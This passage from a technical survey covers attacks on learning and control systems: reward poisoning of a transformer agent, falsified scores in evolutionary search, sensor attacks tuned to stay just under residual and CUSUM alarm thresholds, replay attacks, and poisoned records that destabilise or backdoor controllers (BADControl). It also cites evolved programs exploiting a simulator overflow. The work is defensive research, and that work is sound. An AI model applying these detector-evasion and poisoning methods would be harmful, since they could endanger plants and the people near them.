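A designer can also change the learner. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, alongside a population of attackers. The transformer reads a record of past actions and rewards and chooses the next action. Its parameters stay fixed while it is in use, so false rewards affect it only through that record. Each attacker may alter a fraction ε of the rewards (here ε is a rate, as p was for evaluators) and is penalised for exceeding a budget. The attackers learn to reduce the agent's true reward, while the agent learns to pick the right action from the corrupted record.

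In bandit problems, where the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, the trained agent did significantly better under a learned attack than standard algorithms, including some designed to resist false rewards. It was also robust against attackers that adapt to the agent and in problems with several states. However, training requires uncorrupted environments and a trusted source of correct actions. A plant operator may have both in simulation if the attacker has not gained access to the simulator.

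Other researchers design the algorithm by hand. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues (2025) do so in *Multi-agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, for groups of cooperating learners when an adversary can alter the rewards that all of them see. Their algorithm does not need to know in advance how much the adversary can alter the rewards, which is realistic because a defender wouldn't usually know this.

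### From learners to evolving programs

The attackability theorem does not apply directly to evolutionary search. Attacking a no-regret learner takes less tampering over time because the learner tries alternatives less and less often, whereas an evolutionary loop keeps producing new variants at the same rate. Suppose the tank search makes 100 candidates per generation, and five of them would outscore the attacker's favoured program if no scores were falsified. An attacker who works by lowering rivals' scores must falsify five scores in every generation, so the total amount of tampering grows in proportion to the length of the run.

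However, an attack on a loop with a stored archive can require far less tampering than in the theorem. If the loop keeps a score and never checks it again, one false 0 for the favoured program may be enough for the whole run. But the favoured program has to exist before the search can select it, whereas in the theorem every action is available from the start. An attacker who can only alter scores must wait for mutation to produce the program or gradually guide the search towards it, while one who can also write to the archive can insert it directly.

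Intrinsic robustness probably carries over least to evolutionary search, because it depends on a learner that links the rewards of different actions, as in the example with one shared feature. An ordinary evolutionary search scores each candidate separately and assumes no such link, so it resembles the example with separate features, which was attackable. A search that also predicts each candidate's score from similar programs could detect an implausible score, but it might also reject a real breakthrough whose score looks implausible.

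The theorem's second condition, which leaves the target's own rewards untouched, is the most useful part for defenders. An attacker on an evolutionary search could do the same by lowering the scores of better programs and leaving the favoured one with its true score. Retesting the winner would not expose the attack, because its score is correct. The operators would also have to retest rejected candidates on an evaluator they trust. If 5% of the rejected candidates have falsified scores, a random sample of 60 will include at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Sampling would almost certainly miss a single false score at the top of the archive, so every new record holder needs a retest too.

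## Proofs and testbeds: range and consistency checks on live sensor readings

Retesting a candidate gives a correct score only if the sensor used in the retest is accurate. Control engineers have several checks for false readings in the observation stream, the live data that a controller acts on and learns from. They have tested these checks on conventional controllers and controllers trained by reinforcement learning, but not on evolved ones.

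### Five checks on a reading

Suppose the tank gains 1 cm of depth per litre, the inlet supplies at most 10 litres a minute, and the monitoring software examines one reading a minute. Let y_k be the k-th reading and u_k the inflow during the minute before it. The software can apply five checks, listed here from weakest to strongest.

1. A range check accepts a reading only if 0 ≤ y_k ≤ 100.
2. A rate check requires −2 ≤ y_k − y_{k−1} ≤ 8, because the level falls by 2 cm a minute with the inlet shut and rises by 8 cm with it fully open.
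3. A redundancy check compares two sensors and requires |y_k − y′_k| ≤ d, where y′_k is the second sensor's reading.
4. A residual check predicts the reading from a plant model, here ŷ_k = y_{k−1} + u_k − 2, and raises an alarm if the residual r_k = y_k − ŷ_k is larger than a threshold: |r_k| > τ.
5. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up residuals that are each too small to raise an alarm. It starts at S_0 = 0, follows S_k = max(0, S_{k−1} + |r_k| − δ), and raises an alarm if S_k > h.

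The allowance δ has to be slightly larger than the average size of the residual during normal operation, or the sum would grow even without an attack. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review, lists other tests that use past residuals, such as averages over a moving window.

A sensor that suddenly starts reading 10 cm low passes the range check but fails the rate check. If its error instead grows by 0.1 cm a minute, the sensor passes both checks. Comparing its readings with those of a second, accurate sensor reveals the error once it exceeds d.

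### How a bias stays below the threshold

Suppose residuals from untampered readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. A threshold of τ = 0.3 then gives a false alarm about once every 370 readings, or about every six hours. The CUSUM in this example uses δ = 0.1 and h = 1.

An attacker who knows these numbers can report the predicted level minus 0.3 cm every minute. The next prediction starts from the false reading, so the error accumulates and reaches 10 cm in 34 minutes without an alarm. With the CUSUM, the same error takes about 90 minutes, because once the attacker has used up the margin h, each new reading can differ from its prediction by only δ without an alarm.

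Neither check detects the error afterwards. Once the reading is a steady 10 cm low, the prediction is 10 cm low too, and the residual is zero. The pump removes 2 litres a minute at any depth, so the tank's behaviour doesn't show that it is fuller than the sensor indicates.

A false level reading is easier to detect if the plant's behaviour depends on the level. If the tank drains through a hole, 2.19 litres a minute flow out at a true level of 60 cm, while the model predicts 2 litres at a reading of 50 cm. A controller that holds the reading steady therefore produces a residual of 0.19 cm every minute, and the CUSUM raises an alarm after about 12 readings. An attacker could still maintain an error of about 5 cm indefinitely without raising an alarm, because the residual would be no larger than δ. The operators could also remove the warning by accident if they refit the plant model to recent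 readings, because it would then predict an outflow of 2.19 litres a minute at 50 cm.

### False readings that agree with each other

A second sensor doesn't help if the attacker can alter both. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved a general version of this for networks of meters. They write the readings as

z = Hx + e,

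where x is a list of n unknown quantities, z is the list of m readings, H is a matrix that gives the error-free readings for any x, and e is measurement error. Grid operators estimate x by weighted least squares,

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz,

where W gives precise meters more weight. They suspect bad data if the residual z − Hx̂, taken as a vector, is longer than a threshold.

Now the attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any list of errors c. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

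(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual is unchanged, so lowering the threshold does not help. The false readings are exactly those that untampered meters would have given if the system had been in a different state.

With two equally precise level sensors, H is a column of two 1s and the estimate is the average reading. At a true level of 50 cm, ignoring measurement error, the attacker gets these results:

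| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50 | 50 | 0, 0 |
| Add 1 cm to one sensor | 51, 50 | 50.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| Add 1 cm to both | 51, 51 | 51 | 0, 0 |

Protecting one sensor rules out the last attack. Every undetectable attack on this tank has the form (c, c), and if the attacker cannot alter the second reading, c must be 0. An error of b on the unprotected sensor then leaves residuals of b/2 and −b/2. The attacker can still add an error small enough to stay below the alarm threshold. If the threshold for the length of the residual is 1 cm, an error of 1.4 cm on one sensor passes and shifts the estimate by 0.7 cm.

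When two sensors disagree, operators cannot tell which one is wrong unless they know which one is protected. A third sensor lets them take the middle reading. More generally, some methods recover the exact state of a system when fewer than half of its channels are corrupted, as *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work.

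Liu, Ning and Reiter also proved that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters (2 for the tank) can always construct an undetectable attack. With fewer meters, success depends on which ones the attacker controls. Having many sensors is weak protection by itself, since in simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, 10 well-chosen meters were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one estimated quantity.

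The attack is hard to carry out on a power grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the attacker needs access to meters, which are often in guarded substations, and the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns. A single tank's model, by contrast, is simple enough to guess. Liu, Ning and Reiter's proof also uses a linear approximation of the grid. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that residual tests can also fail in the more realistic nonlinear case whenever the false readings describe a physically possible state, however much or little the attacker knows about the grid.

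Water networks have a similar weakness. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) constructs worst-case attacks by choosing false readings at each time step that pass the detector, allow the state estimate to converge and obey the physical constraints. According to the survey in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins*, attacks that respect the conservation of water can persist for long periods and require only local knowledge of the targeted sensors.

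### Replay attacks and watermarks

A replay attack like Stuxnet's, which feeds back recorded readings, does not require a model. If the tank was steady at 50 cm during the recording, the controller keeps supplying 2 litres a minute and the model keeps predicting 50 cm, so the recording passes all five checks. Meanwhile, the attacker can alter the real inflow.

Engineers can expose a replay by adding a small secret random signal, called a watermark, to the control command. The tank's inflow becomes

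inflow = 2 + 0.1 × (50 − reading) + φ_k,

where the software draws φ_k afresh each minute and the attacker cannot observe it. The real level responds to φ_k. A recording contains the response to some earlier signal φ′_k instead, so the residual becomes

r_k = e_k + φ′_k − φ_k.

If the ordinary error e_k has variance Q and the watermark has variance U, the residual's variance rises from Q to Q + 2U. With standard deviations of 0.1 cm for the error and 0.2 litres a minute for the watermark, the residual's standard deviation triples, from 0.1 to 0.3 cm. The software can detect this increase within a few readings.

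This watermark worsens control by making the tank's level fluctuate around 50 cm with a standard deviation of about 0.46 cm, which lowers fitness by roughly 200 points in a ten-minute trial. A stronger watermark is easier to detect but disturbs the plant more, as *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) gives a way to weigh detection against lost performance for nonlinear plants.

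In *DynaMark*, Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust the watermark's strength during operation. The learned policy keeps the watermark weak until the detector's estimated probability of an attack rises. They tested it on an emulated Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated mass on a spring and a real stepper motor. On the motor, they set the alarm threshold so that 0.5% of normal samples would exceed it. During a replay attack, the estimated probability of an attack reached 1 within five samples.

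In emulator tests, a policy that Aftabi and colleagues trained only to detect attacks raised an alarm at 99.8% of the time steps after an attack began, compared with 69% for the balanced policy. But in normal operation it pushed the machine about 100 times as far off course as the balanced policy did. The balanced policy needed only about one step on average to raise its first alarm, so the extra disturbance brought very little benefit.

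Cameras are harder to check because no simple formula predicts the next image. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a compressed version of what the camera should show after each watermarked command. They simulated a robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm, and replayed old images to it in 30 runs. In 29 runs with the watermark, the detector raised an alarm only after the attack began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other run, it also raised an alarm before the attack. Without the watermark, it detected none of the attacks.

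The detector also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 clean runs with the watermark and in none without it. That rate in short runs would be hard to accept on a plant that operates all year. But in a separate test of 30 replay attacks, the robot came within 3 cm of the person in 20 runs when it kept going and in none when an alarm made it stop.

A watermark shows that a reading is live but not that it is accurate. A sensor that always reads 10 cm low still responds to the secret signal, so its residuals look normal.

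In an evolving system, trusted code should add the watermark after the candidate has chosen its command. If a candidate could switch the watermark off, it would gain those 200 points and selection would favour it.

### Measuring the damage before an alarm

A detection rate is of little use for judging a defence against an attacker who adapts to the detector, because such an attacker stays below the threshold. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed measuring how far an undetected attacker can move the plant in a given time, and comparing that with the average time between false alarms. The average time is more informative than a percentage, because a false alarm rate of 0.1% seems low but means about 86 false alarms a day if the detector checks a reading every second.

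The testbed was a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. Its controller closed a tank's inlet when the water-level reading reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m. The attackers, who knew the model and every threshold, made the reading rise more slowly than the water. The tank would overflow if the reading was 0.3 m below the true level by the time it reached 0.8 m.

Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. The single-reading residual check let the attackers spill a large amount of water unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM check prevented the overflow and raised a false alarm every 170 minutes on average. That is still more than eight false alarms a day for one tank, and the estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would have contained only about three.

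In another part of the plant, the attackers falsified a pH sensor so that the controller added too much acid. The best of three plant models kept the pH above the damaging level of 5 for more than five minutes, compared with less than three minutes for the other two, but none of them prevented the damage if the attack went on long enough. A better model can give operators more time to respond, but they still need some other way to notice the attack.

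Using a different type of controller did not help much against false readings either. In power grid simulations, Urbina and colleagues compared a simple controller with one that also adds up past errors. The second controller eventually corrected the effect of tampered commands, but a false sensor reading had the same long-term effect on both.

Newer detectors still have trouble detecting small errors. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests a detector on recorded data from two research water plants, SWaT and WADI. On SWaT, its recall, the share of attack data it flagged, was 0.766. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), was 0.832, so about 9% of its alarms were false. On WADI, the F1 score was only 0.615. The paper attributes this partly to three of WADI's 15 attacks,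 in which the injected errors were smaller than one standard deviation of the plant's normal noise.

In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), a CUSUM detected a simulated attack much later than PASAD, a method that compares the recent pattern of a signal with its normal history. Neither gave a false alarm, but this was guaranteed because the thresholds were set slightly above the highest values seen in attack-free runs, so the result does not show how often either would give a false alarm over a year. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) measures the usual trade-off, in which a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks.

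PASAD may suit an evolving controller less well than a residual from a plant model. Each new candidate can move the plant in a new way, which a detector trained on past patterns could flag as an attack. The residual takes the candidate's commands into account, so it should depend less on which program is running.

### Selection on biased readings

Evolution can act on a bias that is too small to notice in any one reading. Suppose the tank's sensor reads 0.5 cm low, and each reading also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 cm. One candidate holds the true level at exactly 50 cm, and another holds it at 50.5 cm, where the average reading is 50. Over a trial of 600 readings, the first candidate scores about −537 on average and the second about −479. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the reading errors are independent, the wrong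 candidate wins about 99.6% of comparisons.

An attacker can therefore raise the bias slowly, perhaps by 0.1 cm per generation, and the population will adapt to it. After 100 generations, the tank will be 10 cm too full. No one has tested this on an evolved controller, but it follows from how the evaluator computes fitness.

Operators can use the same averaging. If they compare 600 pairs of readings with a protected sensor of equal precision, the average difference has a standard error of 0.06 cm, so a bias of 0.5 cm is easy to detect. In practice, calibration limits this check, because two untampered sensors may also differ by half a centimetre.

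Giving the evaluator its own accurate sensor keeps the scores correct but creates another opening. Suppose the attacker makes only the controller's sensor read 30 cm high. The search adapts and finds

inflow = 2 + 0.1 × (80 − reading),

which keeps the true level at 50 cm and earns a perfect score. Then the attacker restores the sensor, and the tank fills to 80 cm. The plant performs perfectly during the attack and goes wrong when it ends. A simple comparison of the two sensors would have revealed the 30 cm difference, so separating them for security should not stop operators from comparing them.

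Evolution can exploit a faulty measurement even without an attacker. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' accounts, describes a 1997 attempt to evolve control software for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The score penalised high forces on the aircraft and pilot. The search almost immediately found programs that braked so hard that the computed force became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

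In another case, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signal frequencies apart. It worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that chip. Neither case involved a faulty sensor on a plant, but the aircraft example is similar. If the tank's float tended to stick at 50 cm whenever the water rose quickly, a program that opened the inlet fully could earn a perfect score while the tank overflowed.

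A range check would accept the stuck reading. The residual check would reject it, because the model would predict a rise of 8 cm a minute and the reading would not move. The loop should also discard the trial's score and rescore any candidates tested since the fault began. With one false alarm every 170 minutes, as in the CUSUM test on the research plant, ten-minute trials would lose about one score in 17. But if an alarm erases a score, a bad candidate can benefit from triggering an alarm. Repeated alarms during a candidate's trials should therefore keep it out of the archive until someone has checked the sensor.

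## Proofs: falsified sensor records used to design a controller

A search can learn from recorded data instead of live readings. Engineers often record how a plant responds to test inputs, then use the record to compute a controller or to build the plant model that scores candidates. An attacker who gains access to the stored record can take their time editing it and leave before anyone switches on the controller. Several papers from 2026 prove how much harm such edits can do and what a defender can detect. They study controllers computed directly from a record, and none tested an evolutionary search.

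### Designing feedback from a record

The proofs describe the plant by the equation

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k).

Here x(k) is the state at step k, a list of quantities such as levels and temperatures, measured as deviations from their desired values, and u(k) is the list of inputs. The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes the effect of the inputs. The controller is a matrix of gains K that sets u(k) = Kx(k), so the controlled plant follows

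x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k).

The eigenvectors of A + BK are patterns of deviation that keep their shape from step to step and only change in size. Each step multiplies a pattern by its eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, all deviations die out and the controlled plant is stable, but if any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, some deviation grows.

With one state variable and one input, the only eigenvalue is a + bK. Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 1. Without control, the plant halves any deviation at each step. The gain K = −0.5 removes the deviation in one step.

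The designer does not know A and B. The traditional approach estimates them from the record and then designs K. Direct data-driven control skips the estimate and computes K from the recorded states and inputs. This works if the test inputs varied enough to reveal every part of the plant's response. Only one pair of A and B then fits a noise-free record.

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (2021) described itself as the first analysis of poisoning in this setting. Its experiments suggested that very small changes to the data could seriously degrade the controller. The attacker had to know the plant and the design method.

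### Shifting every eigenvalue at once

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues proved in April 2026 that an attacker needs neither piece of knowledge. Their attacker picks a number δ and adds δ times the current state to each recorded next state, leaving the current states and inputs unchanged. With δ = 2, a short record of the example plant changes as follows.

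| Current state | Input | True next state | Forged next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 1.25 | −1 | −0.375 | 2.125 |

All three forged rows fit a plant with a = 2.5 and b = 1 exactly. In general, the forged next state is

Ax + Bu + δx = (A + δI)x + Bu,

where I is the identity matrix, so the record describes a plant with A + δI in place of A. The proof then takes three steps.

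1. The designer chooses a K that makes this apparent plant stable, so every eigenvalue of A + δI + BK has a magnitude below 1.
2. If v is an eigenvector of the real controlled plant with eigenvalue λ, then (A + BK + δI)v = (λ + δ)v. Each apparent eigenvalue is therefore a real one plus δ.
3. The real eigenvalue is the apparent one minus δ, so its magnitude is greater than |δ| − 1. If |δ| is at least 2, every real eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1.

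In the example, the designer sees a = 2.5 and might choose K = −2.5, which appears to remove any deviation in one step. The real plant has a = 0.5 and would settle without a controller. With this gain, a + bK is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so a deviation of 1 becomes −2, then 4, then −8. A more cautious gain does not help, since the apparent plant is stable only for gains between −3.5 and −1.5, and all of these put the real eigenvalue between −3 and −1, where the real plant is unstable.

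Digge and colleagues also proved that a smaller shift cannot guarantee this result. With δ = 1, gains between −1.5 and −0.5 stabilise both the apparent plant and the real one, so the designer might choose a safe gain by luck. An attacker who knows the design method only needs a shift that works against the gain it produces. If the designer always aims to remove deviations in one step, the apparent eigenvalue is 0 and the real one is −δ, so any shift larger than 1 is enough.

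### A forged record without a visible join

In the table above, the forged next state in the first row is 2.5, but the second row starts from 0.5. In a continuous recording, both entries should be the same reading, so a program that compared them would detect the forgery. This comparison is impossible if the record consists of separate one-step experiments.

For continuous recordings, Digge and colleagues give a second method, which keeps the first reading and the inputs, then computes each later reading so that the whole sequence follows the shifted plant. The example record becomes 1, 2.5, 7.25 and 17.125, and each row now starts where the previous one ended.

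The attacker needs to know how the real plant would have carried each forged deviation forward. The attacker has no model of the plant, but can work this out from the record by finding a weighted combination of recorded steps whose current states add up to the forged deviation and whose inputs cancel out. Because the plant is linear, the same combination of recorded next states gives the plant's response. In the example, the forgery has added 2 to the second reading. Doubling the first row gives a current state of 2, an input of 0 and a next state of 1, so the plant would turn 2 into 1.

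Digge and colleagues tested both methods with δ = −2 on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and two inputs. The record had 15 steps, one more than the minimum for a plant of that size. In both cases, the design software reported that it had found a stabilising controller, but all four eigenvalues of the real controlled plant had magnitudes above 1. Random noise of up to ±0.05 in the recorded data did not change this result. They also found that the attack can work with more noise if the shift is large enough.

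### Would simple checks notice?

Digge and colleagues describe the continuous forgery as difficult to detect. It passes a consistency test because its readings agree with each other and with a linear model, but the readings themselves are strange. If nobody touches the inputs, the real example plant's readings go 1, 0.5, 0.25, while the forged ones go 1, 2.5, 6.25. After 15 steps the forged reading would be about 930,000, which a range check would reject. The forged readings in the reactor simulation also grew exponentially and differed greatly from the true ones after a few steps.

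The tampering can be detected because it makes a stable plant appear unstable. If every eigenvalue of A has a magnitude below 1, a shift of 2 or more in either direction pushes all the magnitudes above 1. An operator who has watched the plant settle by itself can therefore reject the record, whatever the sign of δ. In the example, one new observation is enough. With the inputs left alone, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.5 after one step, whereas it would grow to 2.5 if the record were correct.

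This check can miss an attack. In separate one-step experiments, the forged readings don't build up, so they may pass a range check, and only the operator's knowledge of the plant could then expose them. A plant that is unstable without control also gives less warning, because its true readings grow too. And an attacker who knows the design method can use a smaller shift. With δ = −1.1, the example plant appears to have a = −0.6, and its forged readings settle (1, −0.6, 0.36). A designer who wants to remove deviations in one step then chooses K = 0.6, which gives the real plant an eigenvalue of 1.1. The only remaining sign of forgery in the record is that the readings alternate between one side of the target and the other, which the real plant's readings do not.

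*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) examines several statistical tests for subtler signs of tampering in a stored record. They check whether the residuals are larger than normal noise, whether successive residuals are correlated, and whether the inputs help to predict the next state. In one example, the attacker replaced the recorded inputs with unrelated random numbers from the same distribution. Each number looked normal, but the estimated effect of the inputs fell towards zero. With 1,000 samples, the statistic for the inputs' predictive power was 0.15, compared with 233 for the untampered record, so the test would catch this attack.

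Russo then used a numerical search to look for changes that harmed the estimate of A while keeping all these statistics within a small tolerance. On a simulated plant with four state variables and 500 samples, a tolerance of 5% still allowed an average error of about 2 in the estimate of A (measured as a matrix norm), and the tests showed nothing unusual. He also found that keeping the changes small was not enough to hide an attack, because even small changes can greatly alter the residuals. The search worked on one complete record, so its result was not guaranteed to work for readings that had not yet arrived.

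### Attacks that leave the anomaly score unchanged

Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, found changes that do carry such a guarantee. Their defender computes an anomaly score for the record. For each plausible pair of A and B, the residual at step k is

r_k = x(k+1) − Ax(k) − Bu(k).

The score is the smallest total of r_kᵀQ⁻¹r_k that any plausible pair gives, where Q is the covariance of the plant's normal noise. Weighting by Q⁻¹ makes an error count for more in a quantity that normally has little noise. The defender rejects the record if the score exceeds a threshold.

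The attacker replaces each state x with Tx, where T is a fixed matrix. The altered record then describes a plant with TAT⁻¹ in place of A and TB in place of B. Tsuboi and colleagues allowed the attacker to use a different matrix at each step and to add constants, and proved that the score stays the same for every possible record only if the matrix is the same at every step and no constants are added. T must also leave the noise covariance unchanged and turn every plausible A into another plausible A. If the noise is equally strong in all the state variables, T can only rotate or reflect the state.

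This attack avoids both warning signs of the eigenvalue shift. TAT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as A, so a stable plant still appears stable. A rotation or reflection doesn't change the size of the state, so the forged readings do not grow. Because T is fixed in advance, the attacker can also apply it to each reading as it arrives.

The simplest case is T = −I, which reverses the sign of every deviation. For the water tank, x is the level minus 50 cm, u is the inflow minus 2 litres a minute, and the controller makes one decision a minute. The tank's equation is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k). After the reversal, a level of 51 cm appears in the record as 49, and extra inflow appears to lower the level. A designer who wants to remove deviations in one step will choose u = x. On the real tank, a level 1 cm too high then brings in an extra litre, and the deviation doubles every minute until the inlet reaches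 its limit.

Anyone who looked at that record would know it was false, because pouring water into a tank does not lower the level. The theorem assumes that the defender knows nothing about B, so this objection does not apply to it. With a single state variable, reversing the sign is the only harmful change T can make, so a defender who knows the sign of b can stop the attack completely. With several variables there are many possible rotations, and partial knowledge of B may not rule them all out. Tsuboi and colleagues leave this case to future work.

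Their other assumptions also favour the attacker, who knows the real plant, the design method, the noise and the detector, and can alter every state reading. They tested the attack on a simulated suspension system with four state variables, using 15 steps of noise-free data. The defender's score allowed any A and any B. With the untampered record, the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the controlled plant was 0.924.

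| Change to the record | Size of the change | Anomaly score | Largest eigenvalue magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.36 | 60,200 | 0.948 |
| Earlier attack, small change | 1.46 | 3,010 | 1.143 |
| Earlier attack, large change | 21.35 | 22,100 | 1.234 |
| Score-preserving attack | 23.17 | 2.34 × 10⁻²³ | 2.674 |

The hidden attack did much more damage than an earlier method with a change of similar size, but it needed a large change to do serious harm. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalised large changes, a change of 15.55 made the plant unstable, with an eigenvalue of magnitude 1.657, while a change of 8.99 left it just stable, at 0.990. The defender cannot measure the size of the change without the original record, so a second copy or a few trusted readings from the same period would be more useful than a stricter threshold.

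### What no detector can certify

In June 2026, Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no detector can certify a record as free of attacks from the record alone if even one output channel (the stored data from one sensor) was open to tampering.

The proof constructs two histories that leave identical records. Suppose a protected channel and an unprotected one both contain the readings 1, 0.5, 0.25. In one history, both sensors measure the same quantity and nobody has tampered with anything. In the other, the unprotected sensor responds twice as strongly, so its true readings were 2, 1, 0.5, and an attacker subtracted the protected channel's readings from them. A detector given only these readings must return the same answer for both histories, so it must be wrong in one of them.

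Neither adding sensors nor knowing that the attacker altered only one channel removes the difficulty. When checking live readings in a network of meters, the defender knows how each meter responds to the state and can use some meters to check the others, but here the defender is trying to learn those responses from the record. An operator could rule out the second history with a calibration certificate showing that the second sensor has the same sensitivity as the first, but that information comes from outside the record.

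Shinohara and colleagues also proved that data from unprotected channels cannot improve worst-case guarantees. Any plant that fits the protected data also fits the full record, because an attack could account for every mismatch in the other channels. The full record therefore leaves the same set of possible plants as the protected data alone, so a designer who wants the best guarantee over that set can ignore the unprotected data. Those data may still be accurate and useful if no attack occurred.

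The same restriction applies to safety limits. If the record of a tank's pressure is unprotected, the designer cannot rule out that the pressure responds far more strongly than the record indicates. No controller designed from that record alone can be guaranteed to keep the pressure within its limits. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every quantity with a hard safety limit should have a protected record. Signing each reading as the sensor produces it would be one way to do this, but signing the finished file would not reveal earlier tampering.

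Guarantees are possible again if the attacker is weaker. In *Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025), the attacker can corrupt only a fraction η < 1/2 of the separate recordings. The method divides the recordings into groups and combines the groups' estimates with a form of median. Under further conditions, the attack adds an error of order at most √η. If seven recordings of the example plant give a = 0.5 five times and a = 2.5 twice, the median is still 0.5.

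*Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) proves error bounds for a single plant when attacks occur with probability below 0.5. *On the Sharp Input-Output Analysis of Nonlinear Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends this kind of result to nonlinear plants, again for attacks that occur only some of the time. It explains that an attacker who acts at every step, with full information, can create "a new normal" that nobody can distinguish from the real plant. The eigenvalue shift and the rotation alter the whole record, so these methods do not protect against them.

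### Secure DeePC

The impossibility proofs cover only a stored record by itself, so they don't apply when a defender adds trustworthy live readings. Shinohara and colleagues add such readings in Secure DeePC, a modified version of data-enabled predictive control (DeePC). Ordinary DeePC searches for weighted combinations of recorded stretches that begin by matching the plant's latest readings. The rest of each combination forecasts what the plant will do, so false recordings produce false forecasts. The controller picks the combination that forecasts the best outcome.

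Secure DeePC works in two phases.

1. The controller starts with the protected channels only. It adds a small random signal to its inputs, so that the live data soon contain enough variety to show how the plant responds.
2. From the live data, it learns a formula that predicts the unprotected quantities from recent inputs and protected readings. It applies the formula to the old record to reconstruct the readings that the attacker altered, then runs ordinary DeePC on the repaired record.

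Subtracting the repaired readings from the stored ones also shows what the attacker changed. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the evidence comes from the live readings. Only the first few samples of the old record cannot be repaired, since the formula needs earlier readings.

In the simulation, a moving cart had to balance a pendulum. Sensors measured the cart's position, the pendulum's angle and the cart's speed ten times a second. The record contained 120 samples. Only the position and angle channels were protected, and the attacker subtracted the position from every stored speed. Shinohara and colleagues ran each controller 20 times from random starting positions.

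Ordinary DeePC lost control in all 20 trials. A version that always ignored the speed channel followed its targets well but broke the speed limit, because it could not predict speed. Secure DeePC also broke the speed limit briefly at the start, then followed its targets and respected every limit. The paper's general bound implies that the first phase ends within about 40 steps, or four seconds, for this set-up.

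These results depend on strong conditions. The protected channels must be enough to determine the plant's complete state, the plant must be linear, and the measurements must be free of noise. All live readings must also be accurate, including those from sensors whose stored data the attacker reached. This last condition is reasonable if the attacker broke into a file server, but much less so if they control the network that carries the readings. A plant with a hard limit on an unprotected quantity must also survive the first phase, when the controller does not enforce that limit.

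### What carries over to evolutionary search

The eigenvalue theorem covers any linear gain that stabilises the apparent plant, whatever procedure found it. It therefore applies to an evolutionary search that scores such gains on a plant model fitted to a forged record. Suppose the candidates for the tank are rules of the form

inflow = 2 + g × (50 − reading),

with one decision a minute, and the search may change only g. The real tank multiplies each deviation by 1 − g. After a shift of δ = 2, the model multiplies it by 3 − g. The search will keep rules with g between 2 and 4, because only these are stable in the model, and all of them make the real tank unstable. The good rule with g = 0.1 would get a terrible score, since the model more than doubles its error every minute.

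Evolved programs can also contain branches and stored values, which the theorem does not cover. A program that adjusted itself to the plant's response might work on the real tank, but a search on the false model gives such a program no advantage.

The impossibility results of Shinohara and colleagues apply to any design method, including an evolutionary search that uses only the stored record. They also hold if the plant might be nonlinear, because a detector that worked for all plants would have to work for linear ones. The repair method in Secure DeePC doesn't extend in the same way, since its formula is exact only for linear plants without noise.

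Trials on the real plant provide evidence that does not depend on the old record. Before running a candidate controller there, operators can compare the plant model's forecasts with a few fresh readings from a trusted sensor, which would expose the shifted tank model within a minute or two. A short supervised trial of the winning candidate would also reveal growing swings.

A poisoned record can, however, produce a controller that passes such a trial. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues altered tuning data for car controllers while requiring the resulting controller to be stable. The attack made the controller respond more strongly to disturbances at one particular rhythm. An attacker could later trigger this backdoor by driving ahead of the car and speeding up and slowing down at that rhythm. In a driving simulator, the manoeuvre always made the poisoned cruise controllers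 crash when the attacker accelerated at 3.5 m/s² or more, and never made clean controllers crash. It also caused crashes between small robot cars.

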